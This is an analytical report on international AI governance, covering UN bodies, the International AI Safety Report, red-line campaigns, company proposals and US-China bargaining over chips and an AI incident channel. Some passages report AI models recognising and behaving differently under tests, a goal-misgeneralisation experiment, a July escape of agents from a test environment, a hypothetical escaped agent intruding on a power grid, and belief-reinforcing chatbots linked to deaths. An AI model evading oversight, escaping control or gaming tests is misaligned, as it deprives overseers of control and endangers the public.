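They have a harder task than López and Tammsaar did. Besides chairing the meeting, they must get governments to agree on those "common understandings" in time for the review of the Global Digital Compact. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates the review to September 2027, about eleven months after their appointment.

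### What can a forum without power do?

The case for the UN rests partly on the exclusion of many countries from other initiatives. When the General Assembly created the Dialogue, 118 countries belonged to no significant international initiative on AI, according to a World Economic Forum count quoted in AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for the developing countries' bloc, argues in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* (2026) that many developing countries see the UN as protection against depending on technology and rules they had no part in making. He also sees a practical advantage over the summits, because each Dialogue feeds into the next stage and the review could add a negotiated outcome or even start talks on a treaty.

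Chatham House calls the new bodies "mostly powerless". They cannot enforce anything, the rivalry between the United States and China limits what they can discuss, and their secretariat depends on voluntary contributions, some of which may come from technology firms. Experts whom Tanner and colleagues brought together in July doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the two countries first cooperated on specific problems. One thought the UN could at best coordinate what others were doing.

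PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) counters this kind of pessimism with the history of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1953 two rivals held nearly all nuclear capability and inspection looked politically impossible, yet the agency was operating four years later. But President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency, in a speech to the General Assembly, so the precedent is a case of American structural leadership, with the UN as its forum.

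The sceptics are right that no UN broker can get the United States to accept inspection of its companies while its government rejects global governance altogether. But they may undervalue what a forum can do later. In the mercury case, UNEP had its assessment ready when the United States changed its position, and obtained a negotiating mandate within a month. If a serious accident or an election changed the US position on AI, a working panel and an experienced secretariat could save years.

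That argument assumes the forum will still exist. The Assembly gave the panel's members three-year terms but scheduled only one more Dialogue. At the 2027 review, governments may extend both bodies or let them lapse. The co-chairs also change every year, so, like the summit hosts, they have trouble carrying a proposal forward. Gill's office provides some continuity, but unlike UNEP under Tolba, it has no mandate to draft a treaty.

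### The next Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. His successor will inherit several proposals without secure funding and will decide how hard to push them. Guterres gave AI unusual prominence and in September named runaway AI as one of three existential threats. A Secretary-General more worried about wars or the UN's budget might leave AI to the technology envoy. The new Secretary-General will also choose that envoy and, if the panel continues after the review, will recommend its next 40 members in early 2029.

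Guterres's successor could also act more like Tolba, by bringing a few important governments together in private and offering them a draft. The resolution gives the formal consultations to the co-chairs but doesn't forbid this. The new Secretary-General would need the trust of the United States and China, and the way the UN fills the post makes some trust likely. The Security Council recommends a candidate to the General Assembly, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the choice, so the United States and China can each block someone they expect to press them too hard. A Secretary-General whom both accept may be able to get both to listen, but will probably be careful about how much to ask of either.

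## Scientists, reports and competing ideas about AI risk

Guterres's successor will inherit a scientific panel as well as a forum. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. If AI has an intellectual leader in Young's sense, he is the obvious candidate. But governments can welcome a report without changing what they do, so showing intellectual leadership requires evidence that negotiators changed their view of what was at stake or put something new into a text.

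### The International AI Safety Report

More than 30 people write the report, and Bengio has final responsibility for it. According to the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), outside specialists review the early drafts. Senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel then comment on the full draft. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member of the panel. The writers decide which comments to accept, and no government can veto a sentence.

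The nominating countries include China, India and Saudi Arabia but not the United States, which backed the first edition in January 2025 and declined to back the second. Even so, many of the writers work at American universities and research groups.

The second edition came out in February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI is improving faster than many experts expected, that the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and that methods of managing those risks have improved but are still insufficient. In 2025, for example, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Testing has also become less reliable, since models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call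 an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may adopt useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for firm evidence, the damage may come first. West Germany's delegate to the 1987 ozone talks gave the same warning about waiting.

The contributors agree on these findings but not on how severe the risks could become. Opinions differ greatly on loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, while others find it implausible. Loss of control would require a system able to evade oversight and carry out long plans, a tendency to use those abilities against people's wishes, and a setting that allows it to do so. Experts disagree about how likely each of these conditions is.

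One laboratory experiment shows how such a tendency might arise. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, so it had learned a different goal than they intended. A sceptic can accept this result and still expect monitoring to catch a dangerous system in time.

Some of the sceptics work on the report. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani belong to the writing group and Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser. All three think that other researchers rely too heavily on controlling the models. Their involvement makes the shared findings more credible, but the report gives negotiators no agreed answer on how likely a catastrophe is.

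### The UN panel's first report

The UN panel first met on 3 March 2026 and on 1 July published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report covers much more than the Safety Report, including health, education, human rights and the environment, but leaves out military uses. The panel finds that AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent.

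The panel also writes at length about people whom AI serves badly. In Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

The co-chairs emphasised different dangers, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio said science cannot guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa said the forces driving AI forward would not deliver its benefits.

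The two reports agree on a lot, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The panel cites that report repeatedly and has adopted the evidence dilemma as its own theme.

### Speed and approval

| | Climate panel (IPCC) | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
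|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments in choosing experts | nominate authors | nominate advisers, who do not write | appoint members whom the Secretary-General recommends |
| Who approves the text | governments, line by line for the summary | the writers and Bengio | the members, by "broad consensus" |
| Time between full reports | six to seven years | about a year | a year |
| Updates in between | special reports | two in late 2025 | thematic briefs |

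AI assessments have to be quick. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of software task an AI agent can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows between threefold and eightfold in a year. Over a six-year cycle like that of climate assessments, it would grow more than a thousandfold, and governments would be approving a description of systems no longer in use. Even a year may be too long. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* quotes a comment in which Bengio's team argued that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". The February edition used evidence published before December 2025 and judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. That July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. The escape fell well short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, but it is the kind of evidence an annual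 report misses.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommended that the UN panel's working groups report every six months. Governments chose an annual report and thematic briefs instead. The briefs can come out faster but undergo less scientific scrutiny, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out.

"We can no longer say we did not know," Guterres said at the launch, according to UN News (2026). But governments did not approve the text, so they can still disown it. Even approval would not have guaranteed their continued support, as the US decision to leave the climate panel shows.

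### From extinction to "catastrophic" harm

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, including Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Eight days later Rishi Sunak announced his summit, and he quoted the statement in a speech shortly before the summit opened. The governments at Bletchley Park signed a declaration that warned of "catastrophic" harm but did not mention extinction.

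No other idea about AI risk has moved so quickly from researchers to heads of government. The sentence's effect is hard to judge, because Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies six days before it appeared and might have called a summit anyway. But hardly any government had regarded AI as a possible catastrophe a year earlier, and in November, 28 countries jointly acknowledged that possibility. The idea then lost influence, and the Paris statement of 2025 turned to access and energy use. It has since returned in speeches, including one by Guterres in September 2026, but has not led to a binding international rule.

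### An atomic agency for AI

Eight days before the extinction statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two colleagues proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. The proposed agency would inspect and audit every project above a certain level of capability, and could restrict what those projects released. In June Guterres said he favoured the idea, but added that only governments could create such an agency.

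The proposal came from a company and then reached the UN Secretary-General. His expert advisory body considered it and in 2024 left it as an option for later if the risks grew. Governments did not include it in the Global Digital Compact they negotiated.

The comparison with nuclear power leaves out some difficulties. AI models are harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them. The nuclear regime also offered countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian reactors in return for accepting inspection. Altman's proposal offered nothing similar to countries without AI companies, so most UN members had little reason to accept it.

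### Red lines and the scientists' dialogues

Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing began a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists in October 2023. At the second of these International Dialogues on AI Safety, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI systems. Under these, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers.

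Two months later, the ministers' statement in Seoul included a similar danger among the possible severe risks: AI systems that copy and adapt themselves "without explicit human approval". The wording is close enough to suggest a link, though safety researchers were already testing for this ability and officials could have got the phrase from them. China did not sign the Seoul statement, even though Chinese scientists had endorsed the idea in Beijing. The companies at Seoul adopted a weaker form of the red lines, with each promising to set its own limits.

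In September 2025 Ressa launched a public campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, in a speech at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. They gave examples, such as a ban on letting AI control nuclear weapons, but left the final list to governments. The General Assembly had finished negotiating the panel and the Dialogue four weeks earlier, so the campaigners had no open draft to influence. Less than a month before the campaign's deadline, there is no such agreement. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons in November 2024, before the campaign began.

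The contacts scientists made through their dialogues may have mattered more than the statements they issued. Yao and Zhang are now senior advisers to the Safety Report, which keeps prominent Chinese scientists involved while the American government stays away. Scientists also find it easier to agree on what to study than on what to ban. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) includes work on assessing loss of control, which a government can support without accepting any limit on its companies.

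### Other views of the problem

For many developing countries, the main danger is being left out. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, writes in a foreword to the Safety Report that safety in the Global South is closely tied to inclusion, and asks for fair access to computing power and data. The UN panel argues that access is not enough, because a country that depends on foreign models may be able to use AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards.

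Human rights groups tend to start with the people AI is already harming. The UN panel reports that sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse are circulating more often, and that chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs have played a part in several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Governments can act on much of this under domestic law, without waiting for a treaty on frontier models. In 2023, some campaigners objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from people already being harmed.

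Officials who see AI as a race between nations fear mainly that a rival will get ahead. They see a safety rule as a disadvantage, worth accepting only if the rival accepts it too. But not everyone who wants to win opposes safety measures. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management should be core parts of a competitive national strategy.

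Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect rapid technical progress but think that human and organisational change will determine how fast it affects society. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years, so they would ask how to make trials faster while keeping them safe. They reject the common view that superintelligence will transform society whatever institutions do. Some of the industry's strongest critics, they note, share this view with its chief executives, and so concentrate on slowing the technology down. They also reject the common approach of treating existing institutions as fixed and trying to make AI fit around them. They want a range of defences against AI risks, of which alignment, or making models act as people intend, is only one, and they consider resilience the most neglected.

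Resilience means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. A government might require firms that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, or have hospitals keep offline copies of their records. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. But Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well such measures work against AI risks, and noted that the benefits are spread so widely that nobody has much reason to pay for them.

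Focusing on resilience also changes the purpose of an international agreement. A country can protect its own hospitals without other countries' agreement, so a government that adopted this view might see less need for a treaty on frontier models. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) gives a reason to negotiate anyway, arguing that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect how institutions would respond together if prevention failed. The paper proposes shared protocols and standing coordination bodies, modelled partly on nuclear safety and pandemic planning.

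### Why AI has no equivalent of CFCs

Diplomats in the ozone talks disagreed about how fast to make cuts, but they knew which gases to cut. A few chemicals caused the damage, a small number of firms made them, and using less of them protected the ozone layer for everyone. By contrast, each of the views of AI just described involves a different cause of risk and a different remedy, and some of the remedies conflict.

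Open-weight models are an example. Their developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and adapt it. The UN panel reports that this has helped developers in poorer countries build tools for farming and health care, and that nobody can take the model away from them. But for the same reason, nobody can recall a dangerous model, and users can remove its safeguards. Governments would therefore disagree about a clause encouraging open release, depending on whether they worried more about access or weapons. Biotechnology divided governments in the biodiversity talks in much the same way.

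AI's effects also depend on where people use it. The UN panel cites research that found a relative fall of about 15 per cent in the employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while a Danish study found almost no effect. Some AI models also change their behaviour when they recognise a test, a problem scientists did not face when they measured the ozone layer.

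Agreement is still possible. The Montreal negotiators signed before scientists had confirmed the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, while climate negotiators have shared a scientific account for decades and still disagree about who should act. Governments may be able to agree on a single danger, such as AI helping people make biological weapons, without first settling what effects AI will have overall. Bengio and his colleagues have given them a common vocabulary for discussing this. There is less evidence that the reports have changed what any major government wants. Perhaps the clearest case is Andy Burnham, whose compact followed the AI Security Institute's letter, though he had already offered Britain as a broker two months before.

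### Ideas from the companies

The companies that build frontier AI also supply many of the ideas for governing it. Their leaders signed the extinction statement and proposed an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 brought some of them to the leaders' table at its summit in Évian in the summer of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has also pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes technical work on AI resilience, Bengio and colleagues report. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers of the Safety Report. The Council on Foreign Relations counts four people on the UN panel whose main jobs are at large American technology firms, and one of the panel's two Chinese members, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba Cloud.

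A company can gain from warning about its own product, though the warning may still be sound. The warning advertises how powerful the product is, and a large firm can afford inspections that might ruin a small one. Altman's proposal partly addressed the concern about small firms, because it would have left less capable models alone. Self-interest cannot explain why Bengio signed the extinction statement, or why Hinton signed it weeks after leaving Google to speak freely.

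The harder problem is that outsiders often cannot check what AI developers say about their models. DuPont had an interest in what people believed about ozone, but scientists could measure the stratosphere without its permission. They need the developer's cooperation to look inside a closed AI model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies from the outside and gives none of them better than a D+ for existential safety. The institute campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development, so it is not a neutral judge either. Government testers would be better placed to settle such disputes if the law gave them access to the models. For nearly all the leading models, the United States or China would have to pass that law.

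## The United States and China: material power over AI and how it is used

No agreement on frontier AI would achieve much without the United States and China. Their companies build the leading models, and other governments would struggle to enforce a rule on those companies if Washington or Beijing objected. Both governments have used this power often, mostly against each other. In Young's terms, this power becomes structural leadership only when someone uses it to move the parties towards common rules.

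### Who has the power

The United States is well ahead in computing power and money, and less clearly ahead in AI researchers. The table combines the UN panel's figures on computing with two older estimates. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* estimated private investment in 2024. This measure exaggerates the gap because it leaves out much of the Chinese state's spending. MacroPolo, an American think tank, traced the careers of researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2022.

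| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% |
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion | $9 billion |
| Where leading researchers worked, 2022 | 42% | 28% |
| Where leading researchers took their first degree, 2022 | 18% | 47% |

American power over chips depends on other countries. Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. South Korean firms supply much of the memory. The United States claims the right to block foreign sales of products that depend on American technology, but it needs the governments of these countries to cooperate. China also has power over the supply chain because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and chip-making equipment.

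The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80 per cent of the capacity in the large AI clusters it had tracked, up from 40 per cent in 2019. Private ownership limits what a government can promise abroad. The American government can refuse an export licence, but it cannot promise another country that inspectors will be allowed inside an American laboratory, because no federal law gives it the right to require this. The Chinese government has more direct control, since companies there must register public chatbots with the authorities before launch.

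Congress could change the American position. According to Transformer, members had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, and all three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. One would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. If any of them became law, Washington could offer other governments real information about American companies' models and demand the same from China.

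### Three uses for the same chips

Suppose the American government controls the sale of 100,000 advanced chips. It could keep them from China so that American companies stay ahead. It could sell them to Indonesia on condition that Indonesia keeps Chinese equipment out of its data centres, which would tie Indonesia to an American bloc. Or it could offer them to China on condition that both countries test new models to the same standard and show each other the results.

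Only the offer to China would be structural leadership of a global regime, because only that would bring the rivals into one agreement. The sale to Indonesia might be leadership within a bloc if Indonesia shared the purpose and could have refused. Keeping the chips from China is a way to win a race and may be sensible policy, but it isn't structural leadership, because the United States wouldn't be asking anyone to accept a rule.

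### American policy from Biden to Trump

The widest agreement on AI that the United States has led is a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. It urges governments to respect human rights when they use AI and to help poorer countries gain access to it. It is not binding and does not cover military uses.

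The Biden administration got its main rival to support the same text by drafting and persuading, though neither country gave up much by supporting it. There is no sign that the administration offered rewards or made threats. This looks more like entrepreneurial leadership by a powerful state than structural leadership. Governments were already preparing the Global Digital Compact, so they would probably have agreed on similar language within the year.

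In October 2022 the same administration barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them, and it tightened the controls in each of the next two years. Officials said they wanted to keep the chips from the Chinese military. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had also said that in such technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". But the administration never named a rule on AI that China could accept in return for the chips. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a country could escape the trade bans by joining or by keeping to the same limits.

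In its last month, January 2025, the Biden administration came closer to using chips to spread rules. A new rule divided the world into 18 close allies that could buy chips freely, a large middle group that faced limits, and countries such as China that could buy almost none. Companies that wanted to build big data centres in the middle group had to meet American security standards. Access therefore depended partly on conduct, but Washington had written the standards alone, and China could not qualify whatever it did. The Trump administration cancelled the rule that May, before companies had to comply with it.

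Trump has treated chips more as goods to trade. In July 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that renewed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, were part of a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In December Trump agreed to let China buy the stronger H200 if the American government received a quarter of the proceeds. He did not ask for anything on AI safety in either deal.

The chips may also be losing their value to Washington in a negotiation. The H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He noted a "paucity of orders" from China, which is trying to build its own chips and is, in his view, probably many years behind. If he is right, China still needs better chips than it can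 make but would rather go without them than depend on an American licence.

### The American case for staying ahead

Trump's officials say that leading the AI race is a way to shape the rules. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) argues that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The same day, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications to friendly countries. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains that includes Japan, South Korea and Britain.

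The argument has some merit, because engineers tend to adopt the standards of the equipment they use. But using a country's technology does not necessarily mean following its lead. Singapore works with the United States on testing, yet in 2025 its national AI programme built a new model for South-East Asian languages on Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba releases for free. Kenya belongs to the network of national testing institutes and has also joined China's new AI organisation. Many governments seem to want what both powers offer, without choosing between them.

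Bessent also calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. In a White House memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, as Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports. An official who believes this will expect China to break any rule that outsiders cannot check, and American companies to obey it.

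Kratsios rejects a global regulator for a different reason. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes him refusing any "globalist scheme of control". His worry resembles Ronald Reagan's objection to the seabed authority, that a majority of countries with no industry of their own would write the rules for American companies. The concern is fair when a body has binding powers, but much less convincing against the UN's scientific panel, which can only publish reports.

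Trump's remarks shifted during the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Later that month he agreed with Xi Jinping on an alert system for AI incidents, but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. These remarks leave room for a limited deal with China but very little for an international regulator.

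### China's appeal to developing countries

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum for partners in the Belt and Road programme, through which China finances roads, ports and other projects abroad. The initiative called for tests that match an AI system's level of risk and supported discussion of a UN institution for AI. It also said that every country had an equal right to develop AI, and it opposed technological barriers and exclusive groups. The opposition to barriers was apparently aimed at American export controls, though the initiative did not name them.

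China then led its own General Assembly resolution, on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus on 1 July 2024 with American support. It called for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, a phrase that China can quote against the chip controls. Within four months, each power had accepted the other's text. The American resolution emphasised safety and the Chinese one emphasised access, but neither resolution made either goal conditional on the other.

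Premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent body on AI at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the American action plan came out. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the charter of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) there. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that twelve of them were Asian and ten African, and that the others included Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed at the end of the month (CCTV News, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026).

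Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through WAICO's charter article by article. The organisation deals only with civilian AI and is open to every state. It is meant to match countries that need AI services with countries that supply them, train people, support open-source AI, and coordinate members' rules and technical standards. Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and the organisation may also take money from companies and individuals. A member can leave with a year's notice.

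The voting rules could let a minority of members decide. The governing Council tries for consensus, but if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of all members. With 38 members, 26 could hold a meeting, and 18 of those could outvote the other 8. Magliveras worries more about the early period, because the charter comes into force after only three ratifications. Two of those three countries could then meet as the Council, and if one abstained, the other would decide alone.

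On 6 November 2026 China's legislature ratified the charter, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, according to Yicai's *外交部* (2026), the foreign ministry said that 38 countries had become founding members and that China was the first to ratify. So WAICO still needed two more ratifications before it could legally begin work. Signing in Shanghai had required little of the other governments, and their parliaments or ministries must now decide whether membership is worth the fees.

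### Does China lead a bloc?

China has a strong case for WAICO because most countries have no seat in the testing network or at the G7. Xi called it an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership in setting it up. His government was free to stay out, so his praise is better evidence than a signature alone that Kazakhstan is following China's lead. But Kazakhstan also borders China and trades heavily with it, which gives him other reasons to praise it.

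The organisation would also suit China, which proposed it, hosts it, and is the only member whose companies build models near the frontier. A body that matches buyers with suppliers could bring those companies many customers. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes it as a counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, which began under OECD principles, but oriented towards developing countries. Magliveras expects little interest from Western states and thinks WAICO's promoters do not mind.

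China's offer so far is modest. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each member of the Group of 77.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies release their best or nearly best models as open-weight models, which anyone can download. A ministry or a start-up can therefore adapt one to a local language without paying for each use. This has probably won China more goodwill than any speech, although the companies had their own commercial reasons, such as winning developers who would never have paid a little-known foreign supplier.

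A free model is a flawed bargaining tool, however, because China cannot withhold it from governments that reject its proposals. A side payment moves a government towards an agreement because the government gets it only by joining, whereas anyone can download Qwen. China could make future models available only to WAICO members, but it would then lose much of the goodwill it gains from releasing them freely. The free models also need chips to run on, and a country that wants the best chips needs permission from the United States.

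WAICO may therefore become a case of leadership within a bloc if its members ratify the charter and accept common standards that they would not have adopted alone. It is not yet a case of leadership of a global regime, because the United States has no reason to join and China has not offered it an incentive.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI directly since 2023, with a long gap after Trump returned to office.

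| Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials met once and issued no joint statement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | The governments held a first round and agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents |
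| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent |

In Geneva the two sides mostly failed to address each other's concerns. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The understanding in Lima was more specific, and it was the first limit on AI that the two leaders had jointly accepted. It demanded little of either country, because American policy already required a human decision and nobody believed that China planned to let a computer launch its missiles. Neither government can check whether the other complies. Still, a public promise by two presidents gives officers in both countries an argument against anyone who later proposes more automation.

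The Beijing summit of May 2026 ended with no signed agreement on AI, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The two leaders set up a trade board for goods that neither considers sensitive. This kept advanced chips, AI and export controls out of the bargaining, according to CFR's *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*. However, a comment from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

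In September, after the July escape of OpenAI's agents, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts saw some room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the mistrust. Within a week, both governments had announced a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

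### How an incident channel could work or fail

If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and got into the computers of a Chinese electricity supplier, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers and be unable to tell whether it was an accident or sabotage. If their government assumed sabotage, it might retaliate. If the American government called first and described what the agent was doing, the Chinese could check the description against what they saw and shut the agent out. Both countries would be better off, and neither would have to trust the other much.

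But by calling, Washington also reveals to Beijing that American safeguards have failed, and roughly what the agent can do. Officials in Washington may want to be certain before they admit this, and by then the warning may come too late to help. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, so either government can decide that an embarrassing one does not qualify. The other government could also refuse the call, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when the American defence secretary tried to reach him after the American air force shot down a Chinese balloon. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want the two countries to start talking regularly before they need to.

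The dialogue is supposed to go further than the channel. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be useful for any later agreement, because China is outside the network of testing institutes. It could also help each side in the race. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued in July that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China presumably expects to learn something too.

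### The Shenzhen agreement

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but he described the agreement in two ways. In one version humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that picks out and destroys a single truck without human approval would break the first version but probably not the second.

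The Chinese account is vaguer. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xiong (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but mentions no agreement on military decisions. China may accept Bessent's description and have chosen to emphasise other subjects, but until China confirms one version, other countries have no text to build on.

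Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on chips again, extending them to the computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington would all test the truce.

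### Is any of this structural leadership?

The incident channel is the best candidate. The Americans proposed it, the Chinese accepted it within a week, and it brings the two main rivals into one arrangement. But there is no public evidence that either side used its material power to get it. Washington did not offer chips or threaten to withhold them, and Beijing, which had supported international talks on AI for years, needed little persuading. Both governments saw a shared danger and agreed on a modest precaution, and after the July escape they might well have done so whoever was in charge of the talks, though perhaps not as quickly.

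The arrangement is also strictly bilateral, and so far it has not contributed to a wider agreement as the 2014 climate announcement did. The NYU Center on International Cooperation suggests that the deal on AI incidents might eventually connect with the UN's wider process, but the US government is trying to prevent that process from producing rules.

A more ambitious bargain is at least easier to organise now. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the September talks on AI took place within the two countries' trade consultations, so Bessent and He now handle both trade and AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could, in principle, exchange better access to chips for common tests of new models.

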